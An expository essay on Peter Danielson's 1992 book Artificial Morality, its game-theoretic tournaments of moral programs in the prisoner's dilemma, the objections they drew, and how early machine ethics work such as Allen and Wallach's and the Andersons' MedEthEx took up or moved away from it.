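# Peter Danielson's "Artificial Morality" and its place in machine ethics

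## What Danielson argued in 1992: moral programs that win games

*Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* is a 1992 book by Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia. Danielson wrote moral principles as short computer programs, had them play simple games against selfish programs, and compared the scores. His "robots" are purely software. He hoped to learn whether a rational agent with no moral feelings has any reason to become moral. People working in machine ethics, a field named in the 2000s that tries to make machines able to act on moral considerations, later read the book. They have disagreed about whether success in a game is evidence about morality, and about whether machines ought to copy human ethics. Danielson later turned from programming moral players to collecting people's judgments, which raised the question of whether such judgments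 can guide machines.

### The problem Danielson took from Gauthier

Danielson inherited his problem from David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to derive morality from self-interest. The problem is why an agent that cares only about its own ends would accept a rule that sometimes keeps it from doing what serves those ends best. Such an agent has no interest in fairness, so the answer has to start from premises with no moral content. Danielson called this kind of answer a fundamental justification. He assumed that agents are selfish because that is the hardest case. If even selfish agents have reason to constrain themselves, kinder ones presumably do too. He did not claim that people are in fact selfish.

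Danielson argued against the standard theory of rational choice in economics. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book in the journal *Dialogue*, quotes his complaint that this theory "makes morality irrational by definition", since it equates rationality with unconstrained choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), a legal philosopher's response to Danielson, gives the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

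| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). A straightforward maximizer, an agent that always picks the act with the best payoff for itself, therefore defects. Two straightforward maximizers get 1 point each, less than the 2 each they would have had by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. Philipps credits Gauthier with noticing, in 1969, that contracts have the same structure when no court enforces them. Both parties want the deal to go through, but each has reason to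 fear that the other will take the goods and not pay.

Gauthier's solution was constrained maximization, the policy of cooperating with those one expects to cooperate, even when one would gain more by defecting. The policy benefits those who adopt it because people who can tell what sort of agent they are dealing with will cooperate with a constrained maximizer but not with a straightforward maximizer.

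How well this works depends on how well agents can read one another, and Gauthier worked out the condition. Let *r* be the chance that the next player one meets is a constrained maximizer, *p* the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer passes for a cooperator and exploits a constrained one. With the payoffs in the table, a constrained maximizer can expect

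1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

1 + 2*rq*.

Constrained and straightforward maximizers both start from the 1 point that mutual defection yields. A constrained maximizer gains a point when it and another constrained maximizer recognize each other, and loses one when a straightforward maximizer deceives it. A straightforward maximizer gains two points for each successful deception. If *p* is the probability of successful recognition, *q* the probability of successful deception, and *r* the constrained share of the population, constraint is the better policy when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, recognition has to succeed more than three times as often as deception. This condition is demanding, though perhaps not for people who know each other well.

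### Why tit for tat did not count

By 1992 a better-known answer to the prisoner's dilemma was tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It had won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran for the repeated game, in which the same players meet many times. Danielson wrote a 1986 article on its moral significance, which is listed in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications. The article opens by contrasting tit for tat's success among egoists with its low moral standing since the Sermon on the Mount. Philipps reports that Danielson admits in the book to spending most of a weekend on a strategy that he was sure would beat tit for tat, but that failed to do so.

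Like Gauthier, however, Danielson denied that tit for tat has anything to do with morality. A player that cooperates now so as not to lose cooperation later is still maximizing its own payoff, only over a longer period. The repeated game does not require it to give up any overall gain. Danielson held that if the prisoner's dilemma is a good model of moral conduct, it must be so in a one-shot game, where the players have no future interactions to protect. He answered the objection that real life contains few such games by saying that if there were none, moral theorists "would need to invent them", as *Rational Choice for Machines* records.

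Philipps accepts Danielson's approach but dislikes his vocabulary. He argues that reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality, and that a term as general as "artificial morality" should cover it. He has a point about the term, but Danielson was asking why anyone would accept a constraint, and tit for tat does not explain this because a tit-for-tat player is under no constraint.

### Principles as programs

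Danielson wrote programs to implement the kinds of dispositions that Gauthier had reasoned about in the abstract. He wrote each principle in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules and running it checks whether a statement follows from them. A principle has to be precise to be written in Prolog, but one such as "cooperate with those who cooperate" needs almost no rewording. Danielson thought Prolog came remarkably close to the philosopher's dream of an "automatic argument testing machine".

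Danielson then made the players transparent, so that each can read or test the other's decision rule before it moves. In Gauthier's terms, this sets *q* to zero and *p* to one. No cheat can pass for a cooperator, and a constrained maximizer comes out ahead if there is another one to meet. This assumption strongly favors the moral players. Danielson knew that reading another agent's principles takes resources, and he devoted a later chapter to information and what it takes to get it.

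Philipps explains why the game remains philosophically interesting even though transparency lets each player know what is coming. If I can see that my partner is going to cooperate, I can safely take 3 points instead of 2, and whether I do so shows what kind of agent I am.

The last step was a round-robin tournament, in which every player meets every other and the payoffs add up. Danielson claimed that moral agents can solve social problems that amoral agents cannot, and he thought the obvious test was to build small worlds containing such problems and see who did well. A moral principle passes the test if the player that follows it outscores the straightforward maximizer. According to the publisher's description of *Artificial Morality*, Danielson's moral robots "do better than amoral competitors".

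Besides the straightforward maximizer, three kinds of player matter for the argument. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including unconditional cooperators. This is the natural way to program Gauthier's constrained maximizer. A reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson invented, cooperates only with players who will cooperate only if it does. It therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, who would have cooperated anyway.

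Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditionally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price to anybody who will pay it. The reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain, and overcharges the rest.

He also points out a structural difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperation that Gauthier and Danielson had largely passed over. A conditional cooperator needs to know only what the other player will do. A reciprocal cooperator needs to know the other player's rule, because conditional and unconditional cooperators both cooperate with it and differ only in how they would have responded to a defection. There are four possible rules for responding to another player's move, and sixteen for responding to which of those four rules the other player follows. Gauthier's principle can be written as either kind of rule, but Danielson's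 can be written only as the second kind.

When Danielson programmed Gauthier's strategy, he found that it was either not rational or not very moral. If it is written as a conditional cooperator, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators even though it would score more by exploiting them, which is a mistake by Gauthier's own standard of self-interest. Danielson instead wrote it as a reciprocal cooperator, which does exploit them. Gauthier called the resulting player a moral monster, and Danielson addressed the charge in a chapter entitled "A Moral Monster?".

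### A worked tournament

This example shows where the points come from. It uses the payoffs given above but is not one of Danielson's tables. One player of each kind plays every kind, including its own, and the two kinds of conditional player cooperate whenever they meet.

| Score of | against unconditional cooperator | against conditional cooperator | against reciprocal cooperator | against straightforward maximizer | Total |
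|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **8** |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **7** |
| Straightforward maximizer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **6** |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **4** |

Both conditional players beat the straightforward maximizer, the result Gauthier and Danielson wanted. The unconditional cooperator comes last, so the tournament does not support cooperating with everyone.

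The reciprocal cooperator beats the conditional cooperator by one point, which comes from its game with the unconditional cooperator. Without the unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators tie at 5, and the straightforward maximizer scores 3. The choice between the two cooperators' principles therefore affects an agent's score only when naive players are present.

Adding naive players has the opposite effect. With *n* unconditional cooperators, the straightforward maximizer scores 3*n* + 3, the conditional cooperator 2*n* + 5 and the reciprocal cooperator 3*n* + 5. The straightforward maximizer ties with the conditional cooperator at *n* = 2 and leads it by 12 to 11 at *n* = 3, where the reciprocal cooperator has 14. So Gauthier's principle beats straightforward maximization only when there are fewer than two unconditional cooperators, while Danielson's stays two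 points ahead of it however many there are. This is the main argument for calling reciprocal cooperation more rational than conditional cooperation.

The result in this example also depends heavily on which players enter. Here the number of each kind is fixed by hand. If losing players became rarer over time, the naive ones would not stay numerous for long, which is one reason Danielson went on to evolutionary experiments.

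### Programs that wait for each other

The table assumes that two conditional players can settle on cooperation, but getting programs to do so is harder than it looks. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already imagined a one-shot tournament in which each program receives the other's code. If each program tries to choose its move by simulating the other, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

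Howard's own remedy avoided the prediction by using a BASIC program that can recognise its own text. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. In a field of five such programs and five that always defect, with each playing every other once, the self-recognisers score 13 apiece and the defectors 9. But Howard observes that inserting a few extra spaces in one line of the program is enough to make the original and the altered version defect against each other.

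Philipps points out a problem that arises when two reciprocal cooperators meet. A reciprocal cooperator can safely cooperate with a conditional cooperator, because the other will follow. But with another reciprocal cooperator, neither can safely go first, because each exploits unconditional cooperation. If they both defect, the reciprocal cooperator's total in the table drops from 8 to 7, level with the conditional cooperator. If the unconditional cooperator is also removed, the reciprocal cooperator loses to the conditional cooperator by 4 to 5. Philipps proposes that two players following the same principle should cooperate by default when the principle doesn't settle what to do. He notes that Danielson had already offered a more restricted version of this rule in the book.

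Later work on programs that read each other's code found more general ways around the regress. Moshe Tennenholtz, in "Program equilibrium" (2004), treated the choice of program as a move in a game, and noted that two copies of a self-recognising program are in equilibrium, since neither author could do better by submitting something else. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that the FairBots cooperate would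 make them cooperate, so such a proof exists. They find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

Like Danielson, Barasz and colleagues objected to wasting points by cooperating with programs that cooperate blindly, as FairBot does. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, as the reciprocal cooperator does in the table above. They also proved that some extra test of this kind is unavoidable, because within the class of programs they study, a program whose choice depends only on how its opponent responds to it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against the blind cooperator. Philipps had made much the same observation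 about Danielson's principle twenty years earlier.

So it is at least logically possible for a reciprocal cooperator to cooperate with others of its kind, but it is unclear whether anyone could use one in practice. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the setting artificial, with its perfectly reliable exchange of code and its searches for proofs that might take impossibly long.

### No single best principle

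Danielson also used a diagonal argument, which constructs a case to defeat any given candidate, to show that no reciprocal strategy is unique. Other strategies can fit the description equally well, and they need not treat one another well. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson 2002) reported simulations in which reciprocal players formed hierarchies by exploiting fellow cooperators. There are related results for programs in general. Howard showed that, however elaborate a program is, someone can write another that runs long enough to predict it. Barasz and colleagues argued that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with everybody except that program.

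Changing the game also causes trouble. Danielson insisted that Chicken matters to morality as much as the prisoner's dilemma does. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves both may die. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers who are protected by the same dike as a storm approaches. Each would rather the other repaired it, but would repair it alone rather than see it break.

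Conditional cooperation loses much of its appeal in Chicken. A player that answers defection with defection brings on disaster, and Philipps compares it to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming. The bully does well instead, by defecting against players that give way and giving way to those that don't. Philipps concludes that fewer kinds of behaviour are both moral and rational in Chicken, and that lawmakers may have more reason to step in when real situations resemble it.

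If the best principle depends on the game and the other players, an agent that permanently commits to one principle is taking a risk. Danielson's later chapters deal with flexible players, and he let players test and copy one another's principles. *Rational Choice for Machines* reports that, near the end of the book, he argued that a player's interests are best served by "the manner in which he chooses these principles", rather than by particular acts or the principles themselves.

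## Can small games show anything about morality?

The best argument for Danielson's method is that it exposed an ambiguity when he applied it to Gauthier. A reader can accept "cooperate with cooperators" as one rule without noticing that it covers both the conditional and the reciprocal cooperator, but a programmer has to choose between them.

The method also suits the fundamental justification that Danielson wanted. *Rational Choice for Machines* points out that only a non-moral reason to be moral would make immorality a failure of reason. Selfish programs contain no sympathy or guilt, so neither can slip into the argument unnoticed. Danielson did not ask why anyone should be rational, because he thought an argument has to start somewhere. The critical notice agrees with him that a fundamental justification does not require a theory on which all knowledge rests on foundations.

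Some philosophers think that "why be moral?" is a confused question, or that we know right and wrong directly and need no further reason, so no tournament result could matter to them. The objections below come mostly from people who accept the question but doubt Danielson's answer.

### The moral monster

Gauthier objected that winning does not make the reciprocal cooperator moral. Exploiting naive players is also wasteful. With the payoffs used so far, two players who cooperate get 4 points between them, while a reciprocal cooperator and its victim get 3. *Trust and Cooperation*, an article on game theory and trust in human and artificial agents, warns that a badly formulated game model can recommend exploiting partners who have made themselves vulnerable by trusting, and that if enough people act on such models, trust declines across society.

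According to Philipps, Danielson answered by asking what happens to a population over time. Conditional cooperators support one another, but they also support naive players, whom straightforward maximizers exploit, so they indirectly help the maximizers. Reciprocal cooperators push out both the naive players and the maximizers. Philipps illustrates this with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. He then replaces the animals with people. By the same reasoning, getting rid of careless people would deprive profiteers of their income, and getting rid of asylum-seekers would deprive neo-Nazis of their main target. Philipps thinks these examples show that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed, and that a state that felt bound by such reasoning would have ceased to be a moral entity. He still takes Danielson's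 work seriously, because people do argue this way about law and politics.

It is worth checking whether Danielson's reply is even true of the simple game. Replicator dynamics is a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* its average score against the current population and *f̄* the average score of everyone, then

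d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

Consider a population that starts with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and straightforward maximizers, with no reciprocal cooperators. The conditional cooperators' average score exceeds the maximizers' by the conditional cooperators' share of the population minus the unconditional cooperators' share. The maximizers exploit the unconditional cooperators, whose share soon falls below that of the conditional cooperators. From then on, the maximizers score less than the conditional cooperators, and they eventually vanish. By my calculation, using the simplest reading of the equation, roughly one player in seven is still an unconditional cooperator at the end, and the rest are conditional cooperators.

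Adding an equal number of reciprocal cooperators at the start eliminates both the naive players and the maximizers, leaving about 58% reciprocal and 42% conditional cooperators.

The maximizers die out either way, so Danielson's reply must also rely on chance. Once only naive players and conditional cooperators remain, everyone scores 2 and nothing keeps their proportions stable. If random drift raises the naive players above half the population, maximizers can invade again. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting naive players and leaving them with nothing.

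The equation also leaves open whether the rabbits "disappear" by dying or by learning to bargain. Danielson let players copy one another's principles, which fits the second reading. Philipps points to a similar argument in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which held that usurers, like pike among carp, shake people out of their sluggishness and make them look after themselves. German liberals found this persuasive enough that the criminal code of 1871 did not at first mention usury, though legislators soon changed that. Even if people do learn, someone has to lose money first, and the argument gives that loss no weight.

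Danielson can object to the word "monster" because he treated impartial self-constraint as the mark of morality, and the reciprocal cooperator constrains itself with everyone whose cooperation depends on its own. To call it a monster, Gauthier has to rely on a moral judgment that does not come from the game. Either such judgments count as evidence, and the tournament alone cannot settle what is moral, or they do not, and Danielson has to accept whatever wins as moral.

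### Whether the justification succeeds on its own terms

In *No Place to Hide*, Viminitz (1996) summed up the position that Gauthier and Danielson share: nice guys finish first, though for Danielson not necessarily the nicest ones. If so, it would be no surprise if selection had made most of us moral. The article is about what Viminitz calls Gauthier's coherence problem and the solutions that Danielson and the philosopher Richmond Campbell had offered.

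When two constrained maximizers meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, which leads to a regress. Danielson's rule for matching principles and the proof-based players of Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress, at least for programs. A working program shows that some version of constrained maximization is coherent, but not that Gauthier's original version was, or that a person could follow the repaired one.

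Another difficulty is explaining why an agent should act on a principle once it has already benefited from adopting it. *Rational Choice for Machines* recommends examining this in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. Suppose the other player has already cooperated because it could see that you would respond in kind. Your disposition to cooperate has already benefited you, and since the other player's move can no longer change, you would get 3 points by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

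The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated the same difficulty with his toxin puzzle, which Orr retells in *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, a 2000 review of a collection that Danielson edited. A rich person who is very good at judging intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if she believes that you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you violently ill for a day. By eight you will already have the money, so you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka and Michael Bratman think a rational person cannot form the intention, but Gauthier thinks it is possible.

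Danielson's robots avoid the puzzle fairly easily. A program that contains the rule "drink" will drink, because it can't reconsider at eight o'clock. Anyone choosing a program to act on their behalf therefore has a selfish reason to choose a constrained one, provided that others can read it. But this result is about choosing a program. It leaves open whether the constrained act itself is rational, which was the original question for a person, who can always reconsider.

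### What the games leave out

An Aristotelian would object that Danielson's players have no character beyond a rule and the goal of scoring points. The points put every kind of benefit on one scale, although the pleasure of working with someone and the pride of managing alone may not be comparable. The players also choose as solitary individuals, whereas people become moral agents by growing up among others, and often owe most to their own families and friends. On this view, virtues are part of a good life, and treating them as means to a payoff misdescribes them.

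Danielson faces a dilemma. If the programs differ from people in important ways, he has to explain why their scores bear on what people owe one another, but if he denies that they differ, he has a poor picture of people.

The better reply to the objection is to accept that the programs are unlike people. Danielson left out sympathy on purpose, to test the hardest case. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that his conclusions apply to people. A reason that holds for an isolated egoist in a transparent world may be outweighed by other reasons, or may not apply, once the agent has a history and can hide its intentions.

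The complaint about a single scale of benefit is only partly fair. As *Rational Choice for Machines* notes, the theory of rational choice does not specify where our ends get their value, so a payoff can include concern for a friend. But including it changes the game. With the payoffs used here, cooperating always takes 1 point from the player and gives the other player 2. A player who cares about the other's points more than half as much as its own will therefore cooperate without any principle of constraint. That removes the dilemma Danielson wanted to solve, so he needed to exclude affection.

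Tournament scores also depend on a stronger assumption than the prisoner's dilemma does. A player can see that defection is in its interest just by ranking its own four outcomes. But adding up scores over a tournament and comparing players' totals makes sense only if the numbers measure amounts of benefit on a common scale. Someone who doubts that such a scale exists can therefore accept the prisoner's dilemma and still reject the tournament rankings.

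A model can leave out a great deal and still be credible. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) describe a model of foraging that ignores how animals move and how they differ, and predicts only how many will settle at each patch of food. Long-term observation of wild fish and controlled experiments both matched this prediction. The model is credible because it predicted something biologists could count. Danielson's tournaments yielded no comparable prediction about people, which is one reason the analogy with science supports his case less than he hoped.

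Orr similarly complains that some of the simulations in Danielson's collection start from conditions so specific that he cannot see where they would arise among humans or animals. He thinks the collection has this problem less than most work of its kind, and he welcomes its inclusion of an experiment by Peter Kollock in which human subjects played the prisoner's dilemma.

Some omissions are easier to repair. *Rational Choice for Machines* suggests studying a "divisible" prisoner's dilemma, in which players can cooperate in several ways, all better for both than mutual defection. For example, two merchants may both gain from a sale at any of a dozen prices, but they have to agree on one before they can cooperate. Philipps notes that groups may behave differently from pairs, especially if their members are anonymous. A parasite that would fail against a single wary partner may do well in a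 cooperative crowd.

### Who gets into the tournament

Danielson chose his players by hand, and small changes in the list can change how they rank. In his 1998 collection, Leslie Burkholder defended Axelrod's version of the point that no single player is best. In the same collection, Louis Marinoff ran twenty strategies through repeated games of 1,000 rounds. He included a family of maximizing strategies that moved at random for the first 100 rounds to test their opponents. According to Orr, these did well against everything except one another. When two of them met, neither could interpret the other's random moves, and they tended to get stuck in mutual defection. This weakness would not have shown up if Marinoff had left out such similar strategies.

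In ordinary evolutionary tournaments, winning strategies spread unchanged while losing ones dwindle. In his own chapter, Danielson instead let strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies, much as sexual reproduction recombines genes, so that players he had not designed could appear. His research group also put interactive simulators online, where visitors could run such experiments themselves.

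By 2002 Danielson was asking what happens when different kinds of reciprocator compete. The economist David Levine had argued that people in bargaining and public goods experiments seem to respond to how altruistic they think their opponents are, so neither self-interest nor plain altruism explains their behavior. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many such reciprocal preferences can survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive competition with one another. Danielson built evolutionary models with individual simulated agents to test this conjecture in several games.

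Danielson found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation, but not sufficient. Some populations raced towards what he called the "moral high ground". This may be because if others treat an agent better the more altruistic it appears, it gains by being a little more altruistic than its neighbour. In other runs, preferences went through unstable cycles. The hierarchies of exploitation mentioned earlier formed when he gave the agents reciprocal mechanisms. He concluded that if cooperation rests on reciprocity, we should expect social life to be complex, short of the best outcome and hard to change. This conclusion is less encouraging than a table with moral robots at the top, but it is probably a better guide to what such models can show.

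More recent work suggests that the choice of strategies matters even more than Danielson's critics supposed. García and Traulsen examine a population of 20 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the only options are tit for tat, always cooperating and always defecting, two of the three strategies are cooperative, and the model overstates how much cooperation evolves. Including every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move slightly lowers the amount of cooperation.

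In a game with punishment the change is drastic. Players can contribute to a common pool, withhold their contribution or stay out, and may pay to punish others. García and Traulsen compare three versions:

| Strategies allowed | Who may punish whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only contributors punish, and only those who withhold | Punishment sustains much cooperation |
| 24 | Anyone may punish anyone | Cooperation collapses |
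| 9 | As above, but those who stay out neither punish nor suffer punishment | The original result returns |

The right row depends on what the game represents, which the mathematics alone cannot show. If it represents a hunt, people who stayed at home probably could not see who shirked, so they would not know whom to punish.

Another of their examples concerns reputation. In models where everyone judges reputations by the same well-chosen norm, players have four possible strategies and cooperation is high. Letting players differ in their norms as well raises the number of strategies to 64, and cooperation collapses. People's norms do vary in experiments. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) report in *Super-additive cooperation* that a class of strategies they call ambiguous reciprocity, which modellers generally ignore, also undermines cooperation in the repeated games that Danielson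 had set aside.

García and Traulsen's remedy is to include all strategies of equal complexity, spell out the situation that the game represents, and check the assumptions against what people are known to do. The first part would have suited Danielson, who wanted experiments to replace the philosopher's choice of examples. But even with this remedy, evolutionary success would not justify a strategy. A strategy can spread because of who meets whom, even when it is irrational for each player. Suppose everyone either always cooperates or always defects, and more than half of all meetings are arranged to pair players of the same kind, with the rest left to chance. The cooperators will then outscore the defectors and take over, although each would have scored a point more in every game by defecting. In the 1998 collection, Elliott Sober warns against treating evolution and rational deliberation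 as the same process, and in this example they lead to different strategies. Viminitz makes a related point about Gauthier, whose argument was never meant to depend on a claim about evolution or history.

García and Traulsen separate two questions for people who build artificial agents: how cooperation emerges among selfish learners of the same type, and how to design one agent that will do well among strangers. Agents that learn by trial and error to maximize their own reward often fail to discover cooperation, for the same reasons that straightforward maximizers do. A designer also cannot assume Danielson's transparency. García and Traulsen think companies are unlikely to fully disclose the algorithms of their commercial agents, so an agent will have to judge others by their conduct or reputation. Animals can sometimes cooperate by recognizing a place rather than each other. Philipps describes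 large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth at one particular place but would eat the same fish anywhere else.

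## How the machine ethics field used the book and moved away from it

Machine ethics grew out of a practical worry about the harm machines might do. By the 2000s computers were approving credit card payments and driving trains, and some philosophers and computer scientists wanted machines to take that harm into account. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) traced attempts to give AI ethical capacities back to Danielson's virtuous robots. So some of the field's founders regarded him as the first to try this, though there is less evidence that he influenced their work.

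### What the founders took from Danielson

The most visible link between the field and Danielson's book is the name *Artificial Morality*, which is also the main title of an article by Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005). They used the phrase for a discipline whose main goal is to design artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents, and they cited both his 1992 book and his 1998 collection. A year later they gave "artificial morality" as another name for machine ethics.

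By then the phrase "artificial morality" had changed its meaning. Danielson had meant that morality itself is artificial, something that people make and have reason to accept. Allen and colleagues used the phrase for the morality of artificial agents, and treated the source of that morality as an open question. *Socially Responsible (Moral) Autonomous Software Agents* proposed the name "Artificial Ethics" for moral theories suited to software agents and distinguished them from "Danielson's Artificial Morality", while allowing that some theories might belong to both.

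In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind and science, traces his own interest in the subject to an AI pioneer's list of topics where philosophers could help, which included making machines behave ethically. Allen had just accepted an invitation to write for an AI journal. He had worked mostly on animal cognition, so he asked Gary Varner, an ethicist, to join him. They began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. Allen later told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organization, that he had looked for earlier work and found "not very much". He, Varner and Jason Zinser published the resulting article, "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", in 2000.

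These are memories, and Allen admits he can no longer find the remark that prompted him. He may well have read Danielson along the way, but Danielson had not started by asking which moral theory a machine could compute. When Allen and colleagues raised the problem of designing machines that function like moral agents, they referred readers to "Towards the Ethical Robot" (1995), by the computer scientist James Gips, and to their own work.

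The 2000 article also proposed a different measure of success, a moral Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance would allow. Danielson's players had to outscore selfish rivals but didn't have to resemble people. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that their test might set too low a standard, since people often behave badly.

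### Top-down and bottom-up

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, discussed how to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. A designer can work top-down, writing rules that the machine must follow based on an explicit theory such as utilitarianism, or bottom-up, letting moral behavior arise through learning or simulated evolution.

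Explicit rules let people see which principles a machine is built to follow and why it made a given choice. But Allen points out that rules specific enough to apply in every circumstance are hard to write, and that some rules require more information than anyone could gather and process. A machine that has learned its behavior handles new situations better, but the reasons for its actions may be unclear.

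Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, shows what can go wrong with a purely bottom-up system. Its developers trained it partly on people's judgments about everyday situations, and users could type in their own. Allen told the Carnegie Council that Delphi classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and committing genocide to save a certain number of people as acceptable.

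Wallach and Allen favored a hybrid in which training would give a robot sound habits, and explicit principles would let it review the results and retrain itself. For example, a rule never to borrow a tool without asking is too rigid, because borrowing without asking is sometimes acceptable or even obligatory. But a robot that later finds out it has wronged someone should change its habits or its principles. Allen compared this approach to Aristotle's ethics and conceded that the self-correcting part may be science fiction.

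Wallach (2007) classed evolutionary game theory as a bottom-up approach, reasoning that if some human moral tendencies evolved, designers might be able to evolve them again in artificial life forms. Danielson's later evolutionary experiments fit that category well enough. His 1992 players are harder to classify because he wrote their principles by hand as explicit rules, which is top-down, but used the players' scores to judge the principles. His main question, why an agent should accept a moral rule at all, falls outside a scheme about how to get moral behavior into a machine.

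Allen would drop that question because treating the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, as some theorists do, assumes a psychology that machines may not have. He is right that a robot need not be selfish, but its owner may be, and a robot that pursues only its owner's goals will treat everyone else much as a straightforward maximizer would. Allen also says that a robot carrying out an order must not disregard the interests of people it isn't working for. Danielson's argument for constrained programs gives even a selfish owner some reason to want a robot constrained in this way, provided that others can detect the constraint.

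Allen also reached a conclusion close to one of Danielson's, but from studies of animals. Some animals share food or groom one another without expecting an immediate return, and seem to build trust over time. People also deal with strangers by relying on local norms. A robot that works among people will have to both build trust and deal with strangers, so Allen thinks it must be "pro-social, but not foolishly so", a requirement that Danielson's unconditional cooperator fails.

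*Moral Machines* warns that moral capacities that evolve in a virtual environment may not work well in the physical world. This warning applies directly to Danielson's method. He gave his players their moves and payoffs, but a robot in a hospital has to work out what it could do and whom it would affect before it can use any principle of cooperation.

### The Andersons' medical adviser

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, organized much of the early field. They ran a symposium on machine ethics in 2005 and edited the 2006 journal issue in which *Why Machine Ethics?* appeared. They wanted to show that ethics can be computed, and they began with medicine because medical ethicists agree with one another more than most ethicists do.

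Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, describe the dilemma behind their first system, MedEthEx. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The Andersons treat these as prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross, which means that each is binding unless a stronger one overrides it in the particular case.

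The system scores each option on every duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. It then subtracts one option's scores from the other's. Suppose that accepting a refusal would lead to some harm and so scores −1 on avoiding harm, while trying again scores +1. Trying again is then ahead by 2 on that duty, though probably behind on autonomy. The system needs a principle for weighing such differences against one another.

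The program learned its principle from examples. This type of dilemma had only 18 possible cases, and the Andersons gave the program four of them, along with the option that ethicists considered right in each. They also reversed each case to give it an example of a wrong preference. The program started from the hypothesis that every option is better than every other, which is too broad, and narrowed it until it covered all the right preferences and none of the wrong ones. The resulting principle was to challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good. The principle gave the answer that ethicists accept in the other 14 cases.

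A health care worker answers questions about the case in MedEthEx, which turns the answers into scores, applies the principle, and gives advice with a justification. The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take. The scores change as time passes, until the principle supports reminding the patient or, if the patient ignores the reminders, notifying the doctor.

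This small demonstration covers one type of dilemma, and the Andersons took the right answers from a published discussion of similar cases, assuming that ethicists agree with those answers. It shows that a program can extract a usable rule from judgments that experts already share. The Andersons also think the rule is a philosophical result, because nobody seems to have stated it before and because it supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. They connect the method with John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

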